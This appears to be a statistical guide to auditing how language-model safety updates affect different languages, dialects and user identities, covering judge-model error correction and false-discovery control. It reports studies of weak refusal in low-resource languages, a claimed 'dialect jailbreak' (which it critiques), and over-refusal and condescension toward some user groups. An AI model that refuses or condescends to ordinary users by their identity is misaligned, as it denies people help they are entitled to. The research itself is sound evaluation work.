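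An auditor can separate the two causes by measuring comprehension before and after the update, preferably with harmless prompts of similar length and vocabulary, because a short refusal is poor evidence of whether the model understood. The auditor can also compare the two versions on harmful prompts that both understood. Testing each version on all the prompts it understood could mislead, because those that only the new version understood may be harder or more harmful.

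Poor comprehension doesn't explain every case in which English looks less safe. Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension and found them in only 2.2%. After they corrected for this, unsafe answers were still 6 to 9 percentage points more common in English than in the low-resource languages.

Another approach avoids free-form answers, so it needs neither fluent writing nor a judge. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave six models an opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and recorded which reply each model assigned the higher probability per token. The share of agreeing replies was 11 to 36 percentage points higher in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in high-resource languages. But a model that understood nothing would still assign one reply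 a higher probability, so a rise toward 50% could reflect guessing. In several models, the agreeing reply was more probable over 70% of the time on dangerous topics, which is harder to explain by guessing unless the agreeing replies were more natural sentences.

### Translated and localized prompts

Translation can change what a test measures. Ning and colleagues checked 500 prompts each in Bengali and Malay and found errors in 71% of the unrevised Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones. After a language model assessed and revised the translations, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%.

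A harmful request may become harmless in a new setting, even when it is translated correctly. In the joint test by government institutes, Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

Translation errors can bias a before-and-after comparison even when the prompts stay the same. If translation removes the harm from 30% of the Bengali prompts, the update can't reduce unsafe answers to those prompts. A true reduction of 10 percentage points would be measured as 7, and the update would seem to help Bengali speakers less than English speakers.

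Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each prompt was in each language than the model's general safety and the language's overall difficulty would predict. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these differences, but some of the largest differences came from severe mistranslations. Auditors should therefore have native speakers check the prompts with the most unusual results, even if the average translation is good.

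*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared literal translations with localized prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them to suit local culture and speech while keeping the harmful intent. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average probability of starting a standard refusal was 1.05% with literal prompts and 1.15% with localized ones. Localization made little difference because the models almost never refused either kind.

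These probabilities cover a fixed list of refusal phrases, so they miss refusals that are worded differently or in an unexpected language. Some models also produced garbled text, especially in Amharic. But incomprehension isn't the whole explanation, since Mistral gave a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request.

### Does refusal work the same way in every language?

Oppong and colleagues also looked inside the models. At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The average point for harmful English prompts differs from the average for harmless ones, and the arrow between them is the English refusal direction, r_en. The researchers calculated the corresponding arrow r_g for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

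retained share = (r_g · r_en) / (r_en · r_en),

where the dot is the product that measures how far one arrow extends along another. A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far in the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do.

For literal prompts, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

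*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* seems from its title to contradict this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 languages, only one of them African (Yoruba), and found that refusal directions in different languages were roughly parallel. When they interfered with the direction they had calculated from English, refusals fell in the other languages too. This is evidence that the direction helps to cause refusals, whereas Oppong and colleagues measured only a correlation.

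The two results are compatible because the researchers used different prompts. Wang and colleagues calculated each language's direction after discarding harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. Oppong and colleagues averaged over harmful prompts in languages where the models hardly ever refused. A model may use the same internal mechanism whenever it refuses, even if harmful prompts in Twi or Hausa seldom activate it. The two teams also used different methods to choose which layer of the model to measure, which could have contributed to the different results.

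Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less safe outside English because they separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. On their measure of separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so weak separation can't be the whole explanation.

### How a judge can create an interaction

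The 82.9% figure also needs careful interpretation. People in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues found only 11% of the same model's Yoruba answers harmful, but the two studies used different prompts and measured different things. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and had a judge model classify each as a refusal or compliance. The judge may have counted incoherent answers as compliance because they weren't refusals, even if they helped nobody.

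Even when the judge and the people answer the same question, the judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. If the true unsafe-answer rate is p, the judge reports

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first term counts the unsafe answers it catches and the second counts its false alarms. Rearranging gives

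q = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p.

If the judge is equally accurate before and after an update, the constant term cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

observed effect = true effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an update reduces the unsafe-answer rate from 20% to 10% in both English and Yoruba. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 in English, but only 0.70 and 0.90 in Yoruba. The multiplier, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is therefore 0.93 for English and 0.60 for Yoruba.

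| | True rate, both languages | Judge's rate, English | Judge's rate, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.0% | 20.6% | 22.0% |
| After | 10.0% | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| Fall | 10.0 points | 9.3 points | 6.0 points |

The auditor measures a 3.3-point gap between the two effects, although the true interaction is zero. This error is hard to detect from the rates before the update, because missed unsafe answers and false alarms nearly cancel out in both languages. With about 2,000 prompts per language before and after the update, the false interaction would be statistically significant about half the time, and with more prompts it would almost always be significant.

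A judge with constant error rates can shrink an effect but can't reverse it, unless its sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1. So it can't create a false qualitative interaction. But a judge can create one if the update changes its error rates.

Such changes are plausible. In the joint test by Vij and colleagues, people and the judge disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted as safe. Suppose an update teaches a model to add warnings without making it any safer. The true rate of harmful answers stays at 20%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70. With a specificity of 0.98, the measured rate falls from 19.6% to 15.6%. If the model adds these warnings in only some languages, the auditor will see a false safety improvement in those languages.

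### How often judges agree with people

Judges' accuracy varies widely between languages. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili, it disagreed on 5% or less. Japanese has far more training text than Swahili, so an auditor can't predict a judge's accuracy in a language just from the amount of training text.

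In the later test of agents, UK AISI reports that one judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and another about 28%. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers from a test of South Asian languages, and found an average kappa of 0.63 across languages.

A newer judge, GPT-5.2, did better. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two human evaluators and found kappas of 0.80 and 0.83, with agreement on whether an answer was safe 93% to 97% of the time. But they checked only 30 answers per language, so the difference between 90% and 100% agreement is three answers. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. These results are good evidence that the judge is accurate on average,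 but they only weakly support the claim that it is equally accurate in Swahili and Italian.

Researchers often check LLM judges in the languages where checks are least needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge's outputs with human judgments or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Three of the eight papers that made no check used judges on low-resource languages. One study in the review found that judges' consistency across 25 languages averaged a kappa of only about 0.3. Both the review and an industry brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), recommend human checks in each language.

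An overall agreement rate isn't enough to correct an audit for the judge's errors. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe matches human labels 90% of the time, but it detects none of the unsafe answers, so its sensitivity is zero. The auditor needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, in each group and for each version of the model.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

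With good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the auditor can solve the equation above for the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For Yoruba after the update, this gives (0.16 + 0.90 − 1)/0.60, which is the correct 10%. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the standard error 1.67 times as large, so the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many prompts for the same precision. The auditor needs still more because the judge's error rates are also estimates.

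A simpler method doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates. The judge labels all the answers, and people label a random sample of them. Counting an unsafe label as 1 and a safe label as 0, the auditor calculates

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample.

The auditor does this separately for each language, before and after the update, then calculates the effects and the interaction from the corrected rates. Because each combination of language and model version has its own human labels, the method still works if the update changes the judge's accuracy.

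Suppose the judge labels 2,000 answers in each language before the update and 2,000 after, and people label 200 from each set. With the error rates in the example, the corrected effect has a standard error of about 1.9 points in English and 3.6 in Yoruba. Using only the human labels would give 3.5 points in either language. The judge nearly halves the standard error in English but doesn't reduce it in Yoruba, so an auditor there might as well skip the judge and spend the money on more human labels.

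The interaction would have a standard error of about 4 points, so this audit could detect a 15-point difference between the languages but would usually miss a 5-point one. To reduce the standard error, the auditor should collect more human labels in Yoruba than in English, which is the opposite of common practice.

Human labels contain errors too. Vij and colleagues note that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages in their test had few reviewers. In each language, the same people should label answers from both versions, in random order and without knowing which version wrote them, so that a strict reviewer is equally strict about both. If the Yoruba and English reviewers have different standards, the measured effects may still differ between the languages. Bilingual reviewers who label a shared set of answers in both languages could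 show how large that difference is.

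## Stated identity and dialect: who gets refused

Within one language, a model may still treat users differently because of who they seem to be. Users may state their identity or suggest it through their wording, or an app may have stored it from an earlier conversation. An auditor who wants to know whether an update affects Black users differently must first decide which of these situations the test should simulate.

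Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how stated identity and dialect affect refusals. They concluded that models more often refuse users who say they are Black, and that writing in a dialect bypasses safety training. Their data support the first conclusion for one model, but give much weaker support for the second.

### The experiment

The researchers took 2,219 prompts from a set of Wikipedia sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". They asked two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, for a one-sentence response to each opening in six conditions. Three conditions added a biography in which the user was a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English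 of Singapore) or, as the control, standard English. The sentence opening was the same in all six conditions.

An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "provide the full prompt". Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma, with 2,201 answers in each condition.

| Biography | Instruction | Refusal rate | Explicit refusals | Soft refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
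| Black | Standard English | 28.9% | 7 | 630 |
| White | Standard English | 20.7% | 15 | 440 |
| Singaporean | Standard English | 18.8% | 6 | 408 |
| None | African American English | 5.4% | 3 | 116 |
| None | Standard English (control) | 4.5% | 5 | 95 |
| None | Singlish | 0.8% | 2 | 16 |

Refusals were 8.3 percentage points more common with the Black biography than with the White one. Haq and Saldías report a difference of 7.5 points, estimated with a mixed model.

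### How the mixed model works

Each prompt appears six times in these data, and some prompts draw refusals much more easily than others. A mixed model allows for this by giving every prompt its own starting level. For answer i to prompt j, with a probability p of refusal,

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = b + identity + topic + condition + interactions + u_j.

"Condition" means biography or no biography, and the interactions cover each pair of identity, topic and condition. These terms are fixed effects, which are the same for every prompt. The last term, u_j, is a random intercept that raises or lowers the log-odds of refusal for prompt j by the same amount in all six conditions. The model treats u_j as normally distributed, with a mean of zero and an estimated variance.

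The estimated variance between prompts was 100.4, which is a standard deviation of about 10. The odds of refusal for a prompt one standard deviation above the average are therefore about 22,000 (e^10) times the odds for an average prompt. Differences between prompts account for 97% of the unexplained variation (100.4/103.7), where the total includes 3.29, the variance that a logistic model assigns to the randomness of each answer. Both the variance and the share are far higher than in a similar model of how multimodal systems respond to pressure from users, for which *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a variance of 2.7 between test items, a share of 45%.

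The variance is probably so large because Gemma never refused about two-thirds of the prompts. It refused 706 in some conditions but not others, and at most 18 in all six, since it refused only 18 in Singlish. For a prompt with no refusals, six answers are too few to distinguish a refusal probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, so the statistical model can fit such prompts with extremely low values of u_j.

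This makes the odds ratios hard to interpret. For prompts about gender, the mixed model estimates that a Black biography multiplies the odds of refusal by 8.01 compared with a White one. An ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the differences between prompts, gives 1.71. The mixed model's figure applies to a single prompt, and would raise a 10% chance of refusal to 47% but a 0.01% chance to only 0.08%. Most prompts are so far from the threshold that the biography has almost no effect on whether they are refused.

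The 7.5-point figure does not have this problem. It is an average marginal effect, calculated by predicting the probability of refusal for each prompt with one identity and then the other, and averaging the differences. Haq and Saldías also describe a "400% increase" in the odds of refusal. The refusal rate was 1.4 times as high, but readers could mistake the 400% figure for five times as many refusals.

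An auditor comparing two versions of a model can use the same method:

log-odds of refusal = b + group + version + (group × version) + u_j.

The group × version term is the interaction. The auditor should convert it to percentage points and let the update's effect vary between prompts. If an update changes the answers to only a few prompts, a statistical model that assumes the same effect on every prompt can give standard errors that are too small.

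### Does dialect switch safety off?

Haq and Saldías's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialect, because their dialect prompts also have no biography. They call the low refusal rates for these prompts a "dialect jailbreak", but removing the biography lowers refusals even without dialect. In standard English, Gemma refused 20.7% of prompts with the White biography and 4.5% with none, a difference of 16 points. The main coefficient they attribute to dialect, −4.17 in log-odds, compares these same two conditions, because White users are the regression's reference group.

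Comparing the three conditions without a biography isolates the effect of dialect. African American English drew 119 refusals and the control drew 100. The refusal rate for dialect was 0.9 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 0.7 if we treat the answers as independent, so the difference could easily be chance. Counting only soft refusals gives a similar difference, with 116 for dialect and 95 for the control.

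Singlish drew fewer refusals than the control, by 3.7 points or nearly eight standard errors. But the researchers used only one Singlish instruction, and it asked for an "answer" where the others asked for a "response". Testing more sentence openings wouldn't show whether the dialect or the wording made the difference. An auditor would need many instructions in each dialect, preferably written by its speakers, and a statistical model with a random intercept for each instruction.

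The experiment also had no condition that combined a biography with a dialect, so it can't show whether users who state that they are Black would avoid refusals by writing in African American English.

Evidence from another model also goes against the idea that dialect prevents refusals. When Kondapally and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the writers of single tweets, it refused 42% of the time for African American English and 39% for standard English. After fine-tuning to reduce dialect bias, the rates were 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, but refusals for African American English went from 1.1 to 1.9 times as common as those for standard English. As with Slovenian and Lithuanian, whether the training had an uneven effect depends on whether we compare the rates by their difference or their ratio.

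### What counted as a refusal

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit. The other 1,705 were soft refusals, which include requests for the full prompt. Asking for the full prompt is a reasonable reply to half a sentence, especially since the instruction didn't tell the model to complete the sentence.

Haq and Saldías answer that the sentence openings were the same in every condition, so a real need for more context can't explain why refusals were more common with some biographies. This is a good argument that the biography changed Gemma's behavior, but it doesn't show that safety training was responsible. A sales executive who introduces himself and asks for help may seem to be starting a longer conversation, and Gemma ended one answer to the Black biography by wishing the user luck with sales work. Reading the prompt this way could explain why all three biographies increased refusals,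 though not why the Black one increased them most.

If we count only explicit refusals, the order of the two main groups reverses, with 15 for the White biography and 7 for the Black one. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it isn't good evidence of a bias in either direction. Soft refusals still matter to users, because having to repeat a request is a burden even when no safety rule caused the refusal. An auditor should report explicit and soft refusals separately.

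The prompts were also harmless, so the experiment doesn't test whether a dialect helps people get harmful answers. The researchers found more negative language in answers to dialect prompts and describe this as a loss of protection, but few users would notice the increases. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.006 over the control for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish.

Finally, they tested each model only after its safety training, so the cause of Gemma's response to the Black biography remains open.

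### Any identity can raise refusals

The large effect of the White biography suggests that mentioning an identity at all can change a model's behavior. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also supports this. The study tested 15 personas on 16 models, using nine wordings of each of three tasks. The prompts asked, for example, whether "a Black person" would classify a text as offensive, so the model had to predict the persona's judgment rather than treat the persona as the user.

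False refusals averaged 14.68% on the offensiveness task, 5.64% on a politeness task and 1.37% on a task about logical relations between sentences. Removing the persona reduced Gemma2-9B's rate on the offensiveness task from 13.18% to almost zero. Across the models, the Black persona drew the most refusals (14.67%), but the White persona came second (12.34%), far above "a man" (4.32%).

For the Black persona, some models never refused and others refused about 40% of the time. The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas. The models they tested are now old, but the finding is still a good reason not to generalize from Gemma alone.

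More recent models also differ in which users they refuse. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a biography of the user, then asked them political survey questions.

| Model | Conservative users | Neutral users | Liberal users | Most refused race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% | Indigenous (43%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | White (11.9%) |
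| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% | White (22.0%) |

GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time, and its refusal rate varied by less than 5 percentage points on every trait. The three models in the table all refused conservative users more than liberal ones, but the racial group they refused most varied. Testing only Llama 3.1 8B would have shown Indigenous users being refused most, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most.

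Adding text to a prompt doesn't always raise refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts labeled "Refuse" than under prompts labeled "Answer", but most other pairs of prompt types did not differ significantly. An auditor should therefore include two controls, one without a biography and one with a neutral biography of similar length. Comparing the Black biography with the neutral one would separate the effect of the identity from that of having a biography.

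### People who ask and people they ask about

In some audits that report refusals "by group", the group is the people mentioned in the request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. In one set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. Protection against harmful prompts was weakest for people with mental disabilities, and one small model, Airavata, gave harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts attacking them.

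These figures don't measure how models treat Jewish, Latino or disabled users, though what they do measure overlaps with this when people write about themselves. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Al Hasan and Biswas also correct for differences in the share of each group's prompts that are toxic. A model might refuse 40% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 50% of those about another, the refusal rates would be 33% and 22.5%, although the model treats the groups identically. To correct for this, they calculate each group's refusal rate separately for toxic and harmless prompts, then average the two using the same weights for every group. This changed refusal rates by up to 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for another model, Teuken. Auditors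 who use real conversations need a correction like this even more, since different groups of users ask about different things.

### Less educated and less fluent users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) contributed to concern about refusals based on users' traits. It tested three models on multiple-choice questions preceded by a biography that described the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 8B showed such a rise.

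The researchers also judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. Claude refused to answer some of these users on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy, but answered the same questions correctly for other users. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users. These models are long out of date, and the researchers acknowledge that the user biographies, most of which a language model wrote, may be caricatures.

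The study also reports that disadvantages compound, because accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. But we would expect the largest fall in that group even if the two effects simply added together. To show that they compound, a researcher has to compare four rates:

compounding = (rate with both traits − rate with the first only) − (rate with the second only − rate with neither).

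This has the same form as an interaction between an update and a group, and it is just as hard to measure.

### Overlapping groups

An apparent racial difference in refusals may come from another trait. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to answer a survey about abortion as each of 627 personas. It refused at least once in three runs for 75.0% of personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of White ones. But refusals were also associated with youth, less education and stronger religious belief, and one reason given in the refusals was that the request involved a minor. If the "Other" personas were younger, some of the racial difference may be an effect of age.

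With invented users, an auditor can avoid this by testing every combination of traits equally often. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined 3 political positions, 10 races, 3 genders, 6 ages and 5 levels of education to make 2,700 profiles, so every race has the same mix of ages. Haq and Saldías instead held gender and occupation constant, so their result applies only to men who work as sales executives.

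Testing every combination provides less information than the same number of independent answers would. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had about 300,000 answers per model, but these came from the same 2,700 profiles and a limited set of questions. When they accounted for this in their analysis of the models' political opinions, the typical standard error became 2.8 times as large, which is equivalent to having about an eighth as many independent answers. Of the 28 effects that were no longer significant, 18 concerned race.

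Some combinations of traits are more common than others among real users. An auditor can include all the traits in one regression, but if nearly all the older users in the data speak the same dialect, no regression can reliably separate the effect of age from that of dialect. Estimates for small groups that share several traits are also very noisy, though shrinkage estimators can improve them.

### Simulated or real users

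With simulated users, an auditor testing an update can give the old and new versions of a model the same prompts, change one trait at a time, and include harmful requests that it would be wrong to ask volunteers to make. Stated biographies are also becoming more realistic as chatbots store information about their users. But a biography tests how a model responds to a label, and users rarely state their race before asking a question.

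The best evidence against relying on simulations comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which real people attempted shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

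The researchers also had a language model play the customer. Across difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with this simulated customer differed from its rate with real people by an average of 11.7 points for the standard English speakers and 20.3 for the African American English speakers. A generic simulated user can therefore represent one group much better than another. The researchers compared both groups with the same simulated customer, so the result doesn't show how well a model told to write in African American English would have done. The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer, rising on the full set of tasks from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

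Race and dialect went together in this study with real people, so we can't separate their effects. Seshadri and colleagues also report that the dialect gap grows with age, from 8 points among people under 35 to 19 points among those 55 and over. But the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American English, who did four tasks each. The difference between the two gaps is about 10 points, with a standard error of more than 8 even if we treat every task as independent, so there is little evidence that the gap grows with age.

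Recorded conversations would provide far more data, but refusals are rare in them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in about 2.5% of responses sampled from one public collection and in fewer than 1% of those sampled from another, WildChat. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate from 1% to 2% in one group and leaves it at 1% in another. An auditor would need about 3,900 conversations from each group before the update, and another 3,900 from each after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

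A simple test for a difference in refusal rates assumes that every conversation comes from a different person. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that, in a sample of programming conversations from WildChat, GPT-3.5 refused in 36.0% of its conversations and GPT-4 in 27.2%, a difference with a p-value of 0.049. The p-value rose to 0.079 in a mixed model that grouped conversations from the same internet address.

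Recorded conversations also rarely reveal who the user is. An auditor can guess from names or wording, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and tend to make differences between them look smaller. The auditor cannot simply replay a whole conversation with a new model or a different name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which studies users' names, points out that a different first response might have led the user to write something else next.

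As a practical compromise, the auditor can ask people from each group to write opening messages in their own words, all based on the same set of needs, and to describe themselves separately. The auditor can then send each message to both versions of the model, with and without a stated biography. This keeps the natural wording and still allows a direct comparison of the two versions. The analysis should include random intercepts for writer and need.

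## Country effects in online experiments: controlling false discoveries

The simulation by Xie and colleagues flagged three of 30 unaffected groups, which is not unusual, since three or more false flags would occur about one time in five. The simulation imitates a routine problem at internet companies. Before a company changes its website or app, it usually runs an A/B test, giving some randomly chosen users the new version and others the old one. Analysts then repeat the comparison for each country, because a change that does well on average can backfire in some countries. Snap, which runs Snapchat, had users in more than 200 countries, and each of its experiments reported hundreds to thousands of measures.

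Some country effects are real. In one Snap experiment, a new layout had a below-average effect in English-speaking countries and an above-average effect elsewhere. The team then realized that the layout favored content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. They found this explanation only after seeing the results, but such a clear split by language would be unlikely to occur by chance.

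### Three corrections

Suppose an auditor has a p-value for each of m groups. The Bonferroni correction flags a group only if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the largest family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false flag) the auditor will accept. Each unaffected group then has at most an α/m chance of being falsely flagged. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most α. This holds even if the tests are related, as they are when the groups are tested on translations of the same prompts.

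Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer groups:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and flag only the groups before it.

To see why the thresholds can relax, suppose the update had no effect on m₀ of the groups. When the method reaches the first of these, at least m₀ groups remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values is that small is at most α.

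The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged groups, to a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values.

With a threshold of kq/m, we expect at most m × kq/m = kq false flags, or a share q of the k groups flagged. The formal guarantee requires that the tests be independent or that their results tend to rise and fall together in a particular way.

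The table applies both methods to the eight-group example, with α and q at 5%.

| Rank | Group | Change (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +9 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | H | −6 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 3 | B | +5 | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 4 | C | +3 | 0.317 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 5 | D | +2 | 0.505 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 6 | G | −2 | 0.505 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
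| 7 | E | +1 | 0.739 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| 8 | F | 0 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Benjamini-Hochberg and Holm both flag only group A. Group H had 12 fewer refusals, but it would have needed 15 fewer for Benjamini-Hochberg to flag it and 17 fewer for Holm.

The methods differ more when several groups have small p-values. If the four smallest were 0.003, 0.014, 0.017 and 0.022, Holm would flag one group and Benjamini-Hochberg all four. Benjamini-Hochberg would flag the second group, even though 0.014 is above that group's threshold, because the fourth p-value is below its own threshold of 0.025.

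Which groups are flagged also depends on the hypothesis tested. The p-values in the table are for whether each group changed at all, whereas Snap's analysts test whether a country's effect differs from the average effect. In the eight-group example, A and H are each 7.5 points from the average of +1.5, with a standard error of 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.008. For this test, Holm flags neither group and Benjamini-Hochberg flags both. An auditor who reports the Benjamini-Hochberg result can say that the update probably affected A and H differently from the average, but still can't say that H gained.

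### Accusations and screening lists

An auditor who plans to announce that an update harmed Hausa speakers should control the family-wise error rate, because one false claim could damage the developer and the auditor's credibility. If the auditor only wants a list of languages to retest, a few false entries mean little more than running some extra prompts, and Benjamini-Hochberg will find more of the real problems. Snap's analysts set q at 20% for their real experiments. At that level, H would join A on the list in the eight-group example.

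A false discovery rate of 10% applies to the whole list of flagged groups, not to each group or to a subset of them. Groups that barely passed the threshold are more likely to be false alarms than those with tiny p-values. If a journalist picks out the three African languages from a list of 20 flagged groups, all three could be false alarms.

A third kind of statement certifies that a group is safe. Cherian and Candès (2023) argue in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates and the false discovery rate for flags.

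### Experiments with nothing to find

These guarantees depend on accurate p-values, which real data may not provide. LinkedIn tested this with dummy experiments, in which both arms of an A/B test got the same version, so any difference between countries was a false alarm. *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation* (Sepehri and DiCiccio, 2020) analyzed 2,218 samples from such experiments, each with 21 subgroups.

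Their method compares every pair of countries and merges the most similar pair. It repeats this until every remaining pair differs with a p-value below α/K², where K is the original number of groups. For 21 groups and an α of 5%, that threshold is about 0.0001. If all the countries end up in one cluster, the method reports no difference. The threshold is strict enough that the method would merge all eight groups in the eight-group example, although Cochran's Q gave a p-value of about 0.03.

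In the dummy experiments, the method produced false positives slightly more often than intended when α was small, and less often than intended when α was larger. Sepehri and DiCiccio had expected the lower rate at larger α, because Bonferroni-type corrections usually overcorrect. The higher rate at small α is more worrying, because an audit with many groups relies on very small p-values.

The paper shows the exact rates only in a graph, but one comparison allows a rough estimate. A different clustering method raised 7 false alarms in the 2,218 samples, and Sepehri and DiCiccio describe this result as similar to that of their own method with α at 0.001. If their method also raised about seven, its observed error rate was about 0.3%, three times the intended 0.1%. With so few false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.6%.

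### Running the unchanged model twice

An auditor of language models can do the same by putting the unchanged model through the whole audit twice and treating the first set of answers as "before" and the second as "after". The true effect d_g is then zero in every group, so every flag is false. If the auditor repeats this R times and a share f of the repeats produce at least one flag, then

estimated false-alarm rate = f, with standard error √(f(1 − f)/R).

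One repeat without a false alarm is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low, since it would happen 60% of the time even if the rate were 40%. It takes 59 such repeats in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 100 repeats and a true rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 2.2 percentage points.

Each repeat needs new answers, new labels from the judge model and the same correction as the real audit. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the two sets of answers will be identical, so we will learn nothing about the model's answers from the check.

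The check also misses some chance variation. A real update may make the model refuse some prompts more and others less, which adds noise even if the group's average stays the same. To include this noise, the auditor can take the real answers from before and after the update and randomly swap the "before" and "after" labels on each prompt, applying the same swap to all translations of that prompt. This removes any consistent effect, and the auditor can repeat it thousands of times without generating new answers. To include the randomness of training, the auditor needs two copies of the model trained on the same data with different seeds.

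Neither check reveals a judge that makes the same mistakes every time, which only human labels can expose.

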